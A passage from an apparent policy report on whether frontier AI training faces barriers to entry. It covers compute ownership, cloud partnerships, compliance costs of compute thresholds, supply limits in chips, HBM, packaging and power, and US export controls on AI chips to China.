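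A cap could make the same exemption far more valuable. Suppose a government banned new training runs above 10^26 FLOP but left existing models in use. Grok 4, trained with about 5×10^26 FLOP, would have about five times the training compute that any new model could legally use. Newcomers could catch up only through better methods, which the incumbents could also use.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It finds that Google held the most, about a quarter of the total, thanks to the chips it designs itself. Meta held roughly a tenth.

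Chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI has relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only large company devoted purely to AI that owned most of its compute. The estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China, and they count most chips on delivery, which can be weeks or months before anyone can use them.

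Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, image and video generation, and many other uses. By then, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The example cluster, whose chips are each about twice as fast as an H100, would be about 1 percent of that total. The difficulty for a newcomer is finding that much compute in one place, from an owner willing to sell or rent it.

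Compute can be very expensive. Anthropic's deal with xAI for a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one costs up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI suspects that the price includes a large premium.

The unclaimed share of the world's compute may also shrink. Epoch AI gives an illustration, not a forecast, in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent between them and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five, leaving newcomers to bid for a much smaller remainder. Epoch AI thinks chip production would struggle to support such growth for long.

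### Renting from a competitor

A newcomer without billions of dollars of its own can rent chips or find a cloud company willing to invest in it. Either way, it often ends up dealing with the same few firms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are almost certainly the three largest AI clouds, and all three also develop models.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, used its investigative powers to obtain internal documents about three of these investments, and its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to press reports and company statements, the investments were $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic, and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.

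Much of the money that cloud companies invested in AI developers was due to return to them as spending on cloud services. OpenAI committed to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's and $3 billion on Google's. FTC staff call this "circular spending". The arrangement lowers the investor's risk because the data centres remain useful if the developer fails. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself if its partner defaulted.

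The developers got compute, sometimes at a discount. Some discounts were much larger than certain publicly advertised ones, though the staff could not tell how they compared with other private deals. Even the public discounts favour customers who can plan far ahead. Google advertised about 56 percent off some AI chips for a three-year commitment, so a startup that could not commit would pay more than twice as much per hour. Bain and Stigler would both probably call that difference a barrier, since the newcomer's running costs are higher than its established rival's.

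Some startups could not get chips at a price they could afford. In 2023 a cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of them because they needed short bursts of computing and couldn't sign long-term deals. According to another document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, which encouraged hoarding. Developers reported waits of several months that year.

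The partnerships can also make it hard for the developer to switch clouds. Amazon and Google offer their own AI chips only through their own clouds, and software written for one chip often needs rewriting for another. OpenAI still seemed to be moving its code to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their 2019 deal. An exclusive contract also denies rival clouds a large customer that might have paid for their expansion.

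Parts of this account are out of date because the companies supplied information only up to September 2024, when Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI has since signed with Google and Amazon, and Anthropic rents from a direct competitor. Established developers now have more suppliers to choose from, but newcomers may not, because the same deals helped make compute scarce in 2026.

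### What the competition authorities concluded

FTC staff listed access to compute and the cost of changing cloud provider as areas to watch, but they did not find that anyone had broken the law. They said that judging the effect on competition would take evidence from other companies and was beyond the scope of their study.

Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, thought even that list went too far. Both voted to publish the study, but Ferguson's *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined, objected to its section on competition. Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships between five companies could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and that the staff's own hedging showed this. He is right that the documents show how particular deals worked and not how much entry those deals prevented.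 But the shortages recorded in the documents are direct evidence that some developers went without chips, whatever the cause.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was more openly worried. In April 2024 it pointed to more than 90 interconnected partnerships and investments, and said that some large firms might have the ability and the incentive to shape AI markets in their own interests. It also warned that firms controlling critical inputs might restrict access to protect themselves from competition, as Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* reports. The law firm Linklaters replied that the CMA had itself recorded significant new entry by a diverse group of companies, which looks like competition working very well.

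Both claims can be true, because one side counted the many companies that can release a model and the other counted the few that can afford to train one at the frontier.

The CMA also spent nearly two years on a separate investigation of cloud services. Its final report, published in July 2025, treated the high capital cost of data centres as a structural barrier to entry, according to Tech Policy Press. This follows Bain's approach, which counts costs that established companies also had to bear. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status", a legal designation that would allow it to impose rules on their conduct. In March 2026 the CMA decided not to pursue this for the time being and instead opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve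 cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*.

### The charge that thresholds entrench incumbents

So far the barriers have come from the market, but critics of AI regulation fear that compute thresholds will add another. Ferguson quotes his own earlier warning that a hasty regulatory response would "further entrench Big Tech incumbents". The usual argument is that fewer newcomers enter because compliance has fixed costs, which incumbents can spread over more revenue, and because incumbents help to write the rules.

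Compliance has fixed costs. A developer needs a risk plan, safety tests and a way to report incidents whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The total depends heavily on how thorough a regulator expects the tests to be. If a developer needed 40 specialists at $500,000 a year each, the $20 million annual bill would add about 4 percent to the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

In Schmalensee's model, a 4 percent increase in entry cost deters only a newcomer that was already close to staying out. If the entry cost is 0.10, the increase raises it to 0.104, and the newcomer still enters because it expects to earn 0.111. A 20 percent increase would keep it out. If the entry cost were 0.07, the newcomer would enter even after a 20 percent increase.

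This supports the common reply that anyone who can pay for a frontier run can pay for compliance. The reply is weaker at the EU's threshold, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $10 million and the same 40 specialists would cost about $20 million. This overstates the burden, because the final run is only part of what a developer spends on compute. If the run accounts for 10 to 23 percent of the research and development total, as at the three companies in Denain and Wu's comparison, this developer's total would be about $43 million to $100 million. A $20 million compliance bill would add 20 to 46 percent to that total, enough to deter some companies. A $2 million bill would add 2 to 5 percent and probably wouldn't deter them.

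Incumbents can also spread the cost over more revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and $20 million is less than 0.1 percent of that. This advantage matters less than critics suggest, because a fixed cost doesn't change what an incumbent spends to serve one more customer. Spreading it more widely therefore doesn't help the incumbent undercut a newcomer, whose problem is the size of its own bill.

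American state laws reduce that cost by reserving their main duties for developers with revenues above $500 million. For those developers, $20 million is less than 4 percent of revenue. A startup with less revenue has lighter duties than its established rivals, which is the reverse of Stigler's barrier. A growing company might still dislike the jump in duties when it crosses the line. The AI Act's presumption has no revenue test, so the criticism that thresholds protect incumbents applies more to the EU's threshold than to the American ones.

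It is harder to establish whether incumbents write the rules for their own benefit, because a statute doesn't show who asked for which clause. One late change, New York's amendment of March 2026, introduced the revenue test and cut the maximum fines. An incumbent trying to keep newcomers out would have wanted to keep the original test, which could cover a startup with no sales. Large companies would be expected to want the lower fines, so if they did influence the amendment, they seem to have reduced their own obligations without adding to their rivals'.

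There is little evidence yet that thresholds have reduced entry. The EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and compute shortages have affected newcomers throughout. Concentration was increasing anyway. The share of compute owned by the five largest companies rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. For most of that period, the only compute thresholds in force were the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110, which ended in January 2025.

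### When approval takes time

The argument about affordability leaves out delay, which could cost far more than paperwork. The EU and state laws described earlier don't require a developer to wait for official approval of a training run, but a licensing system might. If a newcomer had already rented the 100,000 chips in the earlier example when the regulator began a 90-day review, the idle chips would cost it $324 million to $648 million, about as much as the run itself.

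An established developer could use the same chips for experiments or to answer customers' requests while it waited. The newcomer has no customers, and it may not have enough experiments ready to fill the cluster. Although the rule is the same for both, the newcomer bears most of the loss. The frontier also advances during the delay. If the compute of the largest runs grows fivefold a year, it increases by about half in three months, so a model planned to match the frontier would start well behind it.

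A regulator could avoid much of this by reviewing plans before the developer rents its chips, setting a short deadline for the review, or letting a run begin while the review continues. Those choices would probably matter more to a newcomer than the licence fee.

### Who gains when laboratories ask for regulation

Between September and December 2026, calls for regulation from leading laboratories led to a dispute over whether these companies were also serving their own interests. The case for suspicion is that they already have large supply contracts, safety staff and customers whose requests can fill idle chips, so many rules would cost them less than they would cost a newcomer. A rule that slowed all developers equally would also tend to keep the current leaders ahead.

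One argument that leading laboratories don't support these rules only to exclude rivals is that laws with revenue tests apply to those laboratories first, and a company with only that aim would not ask for such a law. Leading laboratories also have the most to lose from a serious accident, because their models are the most capable and the most widely used. But a company may sincerely want a rule that also benefits it, so evidence about its motives, even if obtainable, would not establish how the rule affects competition.

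The terms of a proposal are better evidence of whom it protects than the identity of its proposer. Exemptions for existing models and long reviews before training favour incumbents, while revenue tests and short deadlines help newcomers. A proposal that combined a strict cap with an exemption for models already in use would deserve the most suspicion.

Whom a compute requirement protects also depends on which companies count as incumbents. Ferguson calls AI possibly the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies. On that view, OpenAI and Anthropic are challengers rather than incumbents. A costly licence might protect them from a new startup, but it would not protect them from Google, which can afford the licence, trains its own frontier models and owns some of the chips that both of them rent.

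## How chips, memory, packaging and power limit new runs

Money alone doesn't start a frontier run. A developer also needs chips that somebody has already made and a site with enough electricity to run them. Each AI chip combines a processor with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds the processor data, and a step called advanced packaging joins the two. Spare processors can't make up for missing memory, so the scarcest input sets the number of chips that developers can use:

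usable chips = the smallest of (processors made, packages assembled, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip, available power ÷ power per chip)

### Applying the formula

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates how much of the world's supply of each component went into chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. In the last quarter of 2025, the four companies used 97 percent of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), measured by value, and 84 percent of the capacity of CoWoS, the advanced packaging process of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. Over the whole year, they used only about 10 percent of the leading-edge silicon wafers from which processors are made.

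They used 97% of the world's HBM in a quarter, so with all of it and the same mix of products, they could have made about 3% more chips. The other inputs would have allowed a larger increase.

| Input | Share used, early 2025 | Most chips possible | Share used, late 2025 | Most chips possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | about 10% | about 1,000 | about 10% | about 1,000 |
| CoWoS packaging | 99% | 101 | 84% | 119 |
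| HBM | 85% | 118 | 97% | 103 |

In late 2025, HBM supply therefore limited the number of finished chips to 103. Doubling TSMC's packaging capacity would have raised the packaging ceiling from 119 to 238 without increasing the number of finished chips. Doubling the HBM supply would have raised output by about 15 percent, to 119, where packaging would have become the limit. Early in 2025, packaging was already the limit, so extra memory would not have increased output.

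These figures are rough. Epoch AI had to guess when Nvidia used the components in its year-end inventory, and it assigned most of them to the last quarter, which may inflate the 97 percent. For 2025 as a whole, the four designers used nearly equal shares of HBM and CoWoS, about 90 and 87 percent. A separate Epoch estimate with different timing assumptions puts both above 90 percent. Another reason the wafer ceiling is unrealistic is that reaching it would leave no wafers for phone and computer makers.

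The table leaves out power, which limits how many finished chips can run, not how many factories can make. If data centres had electricity for only 90 of the 103, the other 13 would have gone unused.

### Leading-edge fabrication

A chip factory, or fab, builds layers of circuitry on a silicon wafer about 30 centimetres across, then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives this concentration as the main reason to think governments could track or halt chip production.

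Chipmaking processes have names such as "5-nanometre" and "3-nanometre", with smaller numbers for newer generations. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's output by dividing its revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, around $20,000 for 3-nanometre wafers. By this method, TSMC shipped about 400,000 3-nanometre wafers and 576,000 wafers of the 5-nanometre family in the last quarter of 2025. It had shipped 72,000 3-nanometre wafers in the first quarter of 2024.

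A training cluster needs only a small share of advanced wafer output. Between 50 and 85 percent of the dies on an advanced wafer usually work, so each wafer yields dozens of good ones. If a wafer yields 40 working dies and each chip uses two, as Nvidia's B300 does, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example take 5,000 wafers, less than 1 percent of TSMC's quarterly output of the 5-nanometre family.

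Fabrication was a constraint in 2024 and 2025, but a weaker one than memory or packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), AI chip designers could expand their share of wafers by outbidding other customers, without waiting for new factories. Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI chip designers combined. The designers had no comparable customer to outbid for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because nobody outside AI buys much of it.

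That cushion is shrinking as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to the 3-nanometre process, where it competes with more of the phone industry. TweakTown's *TSMC's entire 3nm and 5nm production expected to be '100% booked'* reported that TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines would be full throughout 2026 and that the company planned to raise chip prices by 5 to 10 percent. Taiwan News reported that the newer 2-nanometre process was also fully booked for the year, although TSMC could reach nearly 100,000 of those wafers a month by December. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 TSMC's management still described demand for AI chips as far above what it could supply.

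TSMC is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on expansion in 2026 and has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's (2026) account of the company's October earnings call. This spending adds capacity slowly. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona fab and is installing equipment, but production starts only in the third quarter of 2027, which is ahead of schedule. A further 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, announced on the same call, should begin production in the first half of 2028. TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to grow sooner, more than doubling in 2027, as 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) reports.

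The obvious alternative to TSMC is Samsung, which is equipping a fab in Taylor, Texas, and expects its 2-nanometre orders to more than double in 2026. But Samsung also expects demand for its advanced processes to exceed capacity. Elon Musk's planned Terafab project might add another source, but TSMC is discussing whether it could use capacity there if it runs the factory itself, so TSMC could end up controlling this supply too.

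Chip production adds to the delay from construction. Epoch AI estimates that a factory fabricates the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so a customer would wait about that long even if every production line had a free slot today.

### Advanced packaging

In CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), TSMC places the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries dense wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the processors and the memory. When CoWoS packaging fails, the manufacturer loses the processor and the memory as well as the package. According to Epoch AI, 95 to 99 percent of packages survive the mature version of the process, and somewhat fewer survive the version used for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

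TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch relies on industry estimates. These put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch uses a range of 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. TrendForce's newer *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), which draws on Taiwanese press reports, gives a higher estimate of 120,000 to 140,000, plus 50,000 to 60,000 from outside packaging companies. It also forecasts that the shortfall against demand will shrink from about 20 percent in June 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year.

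Forecasts of shortages have a mixed record. In 2025 DIGITIMES thought a shortage in 2026 fairly unlikely, because export restrictions would cut sales to China while TSMC and others expanded. The expansion happened, but there was still a 20 percent gap between supply and demand in the middle of 2026.

Nvidia has reserved at least half of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity for 2026. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, cites a report that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for the year. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* puts the booking at about 650,000. It also describes 140,000 wafers a month as a year-end target, so the 2026 total will be well below twelve times that. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 130,000, TSMC would package about 1.2 million over the year. Nvidia's share would be just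 over half on the lower estimate and about two-thirds on the higher. Broadcom, which builds Google's chips, and AMD are next in line, and a company with a new chip design would have to bid for what remains.

Growth in wafer count also overstates growth in the number of chips, because packages are getting bigger. Engineers measure packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC now mass-produces five-reticle packages and is developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions. By area alone, a wafer holds at most 16 of the five-reticle packages, 9 of the nine-reticle or 5 of the fourteen-reticle, and its round edge wastes some of that space. Each larger package does more computing, which partly offsets the drop in number.

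TSMC is responding with CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. TrendForce expects pilot production in mid-2027 and full production between 2028 and 2029. Intel already offers a rival technology, EMIB, at competitive cost. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, says CoWoS is still customers' first choice. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but TSMC's order book supports the claim.

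### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers. The manufacturer stacks eight or more memory dies and runs connections vertically through them, and the stack sits right beside the processor. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

Demand for HBM has grown because designers are making more chips and putting more memory in each. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, up from 80 in the H100. The world HBM market roughly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, while Nvidia's purchases nearly tripled and its share rose from 46 to 69 percent. American restrictions on sales to China also left more of the supply for American designers. According to Epoch AI, memory made up 63 percent of the four designers' spending on chip components by the end of 2025, up from 52 percent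 at the start of 2024.

The manufacturers have already committed much of their future output. SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). It has long-term agreements with 14 large customers, including leading cloud companies. The Standard's *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026) reports that these agreements typically last five years. They include deposits and a price range agreed in advance, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*.

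Signed agreements cover somewhat more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company calls that capacity "effectively sold out" because it also counts demand that it is still discussing with existing customers. The volume and price of its HBM for 2027 are settled, but a buyer with enough money could in principle still get a contract for later years. The buyer would have to outbid existing customers, which SK Hynix has good reason to keep.

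권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*, reports that Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and still receives requests for more. The company has signed long-term memory contracts with ten large customers, is negotiating with ten others, and aims to commit 60 to 70 percent of its 2030 capacity to such contracts.

New memory fabs will add supply slowly. SK hynix's M15X fab should reach full capacity at the end of 2026, and its first fab at Yongin is due to start adding output in 2027. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, expects new fabs to make a meaningful difference only in 2027 and 2028. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because the newest processes are difficult and fabs take a long time to build. Its managers also warned that memory output won't grow in proportion to the number of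 fabs, because each new generation takes more production steps. Samsung adds that the dies for its next two generations are larger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

SK Hynix's forecast for 2030 deserves some doubt, because a company with an operating margin of 80 percent has an interest in telling investors that the shortage will last. Its customers' behaviour is more persuasive, since major buyers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines and even its EUV machines, according to Epoch AI.

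Memory suppliers also limit expansion on purpose, because the industry has a long history of gluts. SK Hynix plans to build the shells of its new fabs early but open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand appears. Before investing, it checks customers' finances as well as their forecasts. New capacity will therefore tend to follow demand that someone has already guaranteed.

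Designers can make more chips from a limited supply of memory dies by putting fewer dies in each stack. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) describes some customers, reportedly including Nvidia, moving from stacks of twelve dies to stacks of eight. Suppose a manufacturer has 1.2 million dies and each chip takes eight stacks. With twelve dies per stack, there are 100,000 stacks, enough for 12,500 chips. With eight dies per stack, there are 150,000 stacks, enough for 18,750 chips, or 50% more. Each chip has a third less memory unless the individual dies hold more, which SK Hynix says the next generation will.

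### Power

Finished chips need a site with enough power to run them, and newer chips draw more. According to Matsuoka, an H100 draws 700 watts, a chip in Nvidia's GB300 system 1,400 and a Rubin chip 1,800. Cooling, networking and host computers add to that, so Grok 4's training run drew nearly 1.3 kilowatts per H100, about 1.8 times the chip's own draw. If newer chips have the same proportional overhead, 100,000 GB300 chips would need around 250 megawatts and 100,000 Rubin chips around 320.

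A developer with 100,000 GB300 chips and a 150-megawatt connection could therefore run only about 60,000 of them. Buying another 100,000 wouldn't change that.

A data centre that needs a connection of this size normally applies to a utility or grid operator, which studies whether its power stations and lines can carry the extra load. Someone may have to build a substation or a new line first. Only a few factories make the large transformers that step the voltage down for the site. A developer can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, but then it needs the turbines, a gas supply and often an environmental permit. Any of these can delay a site that is otherwise ready.

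J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, said in April 2026 that the power available through the end of the year was "already all spoken for", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030. That increase equals a constant draw of 53 gigawatts, enough for more than 200 clusters of 250 megawatts, though much of it will go to uses other than training.

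Power differs from the other inputs in that its owner can use it again. Chips wear out or fall behind, but the grid connection remains, and newer chips do more with each watt. Matsuoka calculates that Rubin moves 2.2 times as much data to and from memory per watt as an H100. He writes the condition for replacing old chips on a power-limited site as

β_new × (p − c_new) > β_old × (p − c_old)

Here β is the work a chip does per watt, p is the market price of that work, and c is its cost. For the old chip, c excludes the purchase price, which the owner has already paid. A new chip that costs more per unit of work can still be worth installing because it does more work with the same electricity. An incumbent can therefore increase its computing power by replacing old chips on its existing grid connection, while a newcomer has to apply for a connection.

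Governments can also make power scarce deliberately. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, with exemptions. Sites that are already connected can keep running, so a pause on approvals mainly limits entry by later developers. The effect on them depends on the exemptions. Exempting projects that are already far along protects whoever applied first, while exempting sites with their own generation favours companies that can get turbines. Developers can also build in another state or rent space in a data centre that already has power, so a pause in one state delays runs more often than it prevents them.

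Proposed moratoriums on new data centres would go further, because developers could not avoid them by generating power on site. They would also affect more than frontier training, since a planning authority may struggle to distinguish a training data centre from one for video streaming, and a rule based on megawatts would treat both the same. Over a few years, moratoriums could limit training less than other uses, because a leading developer can move its most important work to existing sites and postpone the rest. A newcomer with no existing site could not do this.

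### Why inference competes for the same chips

Chips, memory, packaging and power have uses other than training, and some may pay better. When a language model answers a request, it first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the processor busy. It then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Patel and Singh explain that the speed of this second phase depends mostly on how fast the chip can read its memory, because it has to fetch the model's weights again for every token.

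Google's Ironwood chip can perform 2.3×10^15 operations a second but can read only 7.3×10^12 bytes a second from memory, so it must do about 315 operations with each byte to reach full speed. Producing one token for one user takes about two operations per weight, and a 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, so the chip does only about one operation per byte and runs at roughly 0.3 percent of its top speed. Serving many users together raises that percentage, because the chip reads the weights once for all of them.

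But each conversation also needs a cache, a store of intermediate results that the model reads for every new token. According to Patel and Singh, the weights of Llama 3 70B, a model Meta released in 2024, take up 140 gigabytes, and the cache for one very long conversation takes up another 43. A B300 with 288 gigabytes of memory can therefore hold the model and three such conversations. Larger models need more memory. Matsuoka estimates that a single copy of a leading open model of 2026 needs around 750 gigabytes before any caches, which is the memory of about ten H100s or three GB300 chips.

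Inference needs chips with plenty of fast memory, and so does training, which has to hold the weights, the pending corrections to them and the intermediate results of each batch. Reinforcement learning makes their hardware needs even more similar, since most of that stage consists of generating attempts, which is itself inference. Some companies make inference chips that keep data on the processor and use no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). These could eventually ease the competition between training and inference for chips, but Patel and Singh estimate that graphics processors, the general-purpose type that Nvidia sells, account for about 80 percent of revenue from AI chips.

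Competition for computing power was visible in the spring of 2026. The *Hindustan Times* article reports that business customers' use of OpenAI's models rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March. OpenAI dropped its video app Sora, partly to free computing power for other products, and Anthropic limited customers' use at busy times. The hourly rental price of an Nvidia Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months.

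A newcomer bidding for a cluster often competes with a company that would use the chips to serve waiting customers rather than to train a model. That company can earn revenue from each additional chip the same day, while the newcomer's model will earn nothing until months after the run begins, if it earns anything.

### Which input binds now

Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that memory is the bottleneck. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) notes that the wait for AI chips did not shorten when packaging capacity caught up, and argues that the constraint had moved to the allocation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI dates the change to 2025 and expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027. The International Energy Agency independently expects a shortage until at least the end of 2027.

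SK Hynix says its customers want more than twice what it can supply. That figure probably overstates demand, because buyers who expect rationing have an incentive to ask for too much and to ask several suppliers at once. The switch to shorter stacks is better evidence of a memory shortage. Designers wouldn't accept less memory per chip to get more chips unless they had processors and packaging to use with the memory they saved.

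SK Hynix also expects a wide gap in 2027 between growth in memory supply and growth in cloud companies' power and spending. It forecasts that the power capacity these companies have secured will grow by more than 100 percent and their capital spending by more than 60 percent, while the DRAM market can meet demand growth of only around 25 percent. The DRAM figure covers all DRAM, not just HBM, and secured power capacity may include power that is not yet available.

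Some well-placed people would give a different answer. TSMC considers its capacity far short of demand, and Epoch AI expects fabrication to tighten as AI chips move to the 3-nanometre process. Kardwell blames both power and construction times. Matsuoka treats memory as the main driver of cost but thinks nearly all sites are short of power too. These views are more compatible than they appear, because memory seems to limit how many chips the world can make, while power and construction limit how many a particular region or company can switch on.

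The input that most limits new runs could also change within a year, as it did between early and late 2025. If a government restricted packaging today to slow frontier training, it might at first remove only spare capacity. But the shortfalls are fairly similar in size, so it wouldn't have to cut much before packaging became the limit again.

### Scarcity with and without a contract

Most AI developers buy or rent finished chips rather than buying HBM themselves, so the shortage affects them through prices, waiting times and contract terms. A newcomer has no older fixed-price contract, so it pays any price rise at once. The 90-day run in the earlier example takes 216 million chip-hours on chips about as fast as Blackwell, which costs $594 million at $2.75 an hour and $881 million at $4.08. A newcomer that spent those two months raising money would have paid almost $290 million more for the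 run.

Contract length can matter more than price. In late 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years, up from one. Anyone who rented 100,000 chips for three years would pay for 2.6 billion chip-hours, even if the training run used only 8 percent of them. Even at $2 an hour, that would cost about $5.3 billion. A newcomer without customers would have to sublet the chips for the rest of the contract or find another use for them.

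Matsuoka estimates the incumbents' advantage by comparing the full cost of new equipment with the running cost of older, paid-off chips, per petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data moved to and from memory. In 2026 a new entrant pays about $0.174 and the incumbent $0.054, a ratio of 3.2. The ratio falls to 1.9 in 2027, when Rubin arrives, then returns to about 3, or rises above 4 if the memory shortage continues. He concludes that the advantage passes from one incumbent to another as they pay off each generation of chips, and never reaches entrants.

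The ratio exaggerates the difference for frontier training. It describes inference, and an incumbent training a leading model will mostly use new chips, which it buys at the same high prices as an entrant. The ratio also leaves out the rent that the incumbent could earn on its old chips, which is considerable in a shortage. The finding that an entrant's disadvantage is smallest in 2027 depends on assumptions about chip prices that could easily be wrong.

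A well-funded newcomer could avoid Nvidia's profit margin by designing its own chip, but it would then have to secure packaging and memory itself, queuing behind customers with five-year agreements and deposits. Matsuoka gives a company that puts its own chips in a new data centre a 25 percent chance of success, 34 percent of a mediocre result and 41 percent of a loss. These percentages come from a scenario model and shouldn't be taken too literally, but they rest on the sound reasoning that a custom chip removes the designer's margin without lowering the price of memory.

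Long contracts also carry risk, because a buyer that has promised to take memory or rent chips until 2031 must pay even if its customers leave or better methods make the chips unnecessary. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reports that Zavier Wong, a market analyst, told AFP that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers slowed their spending or AI laboratories slowed the development of new models. In that case, incumbents would be bound by commitments made at peak prices, while a newcomer that couldn't get a contract in 2026 could rent the same chips for much less.

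## What export controls on China show about entry limits

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. It did this to slow China's military modernisation, not to make AI development safer, but the controls also work as an entry limit for Chinese developers. Governments have rarely denied the inputs of frontier training to developers with the money and skill to use them, and these controls are the main exception and the entry limit with the longest record.

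### What the controls cover

The controls apply to chipmaking machines, memory and finished chips. The US and Dutch governments have kept ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China since 2019, and US rules have banned sales of high-bandwidth memory there since December 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The rules also set a performance limit for finished chips.

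The main limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. It runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but its TPP is the same, so a seller can't lower the figure by quoting the speed for 8-bit numbers instead.

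At first, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded that limit and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by selling China a version of the H100 with slower links. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test and adopted "performance density", as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Performance density is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres.

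Density matters because a designer could otherwise avoid the TPP limit by dividing a fast processor into slower ones. An H100 has an area of about 800 square millimetres and a density of about 20. If Nvidia sold each quarter of it as a separate chip, each chip would have a TPP of 4,000, which is under the limit, but its density would still be 20. The 2023 rule would cover all four chips because it applies to any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

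A limit on a chip's processing speed leaves its other features unrestricted. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much slower than the H100 but could read its memory faster, which made it well suited to inference. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies have also bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and design cards this year for AI work because these cards fall just under the limits.

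### Changes from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
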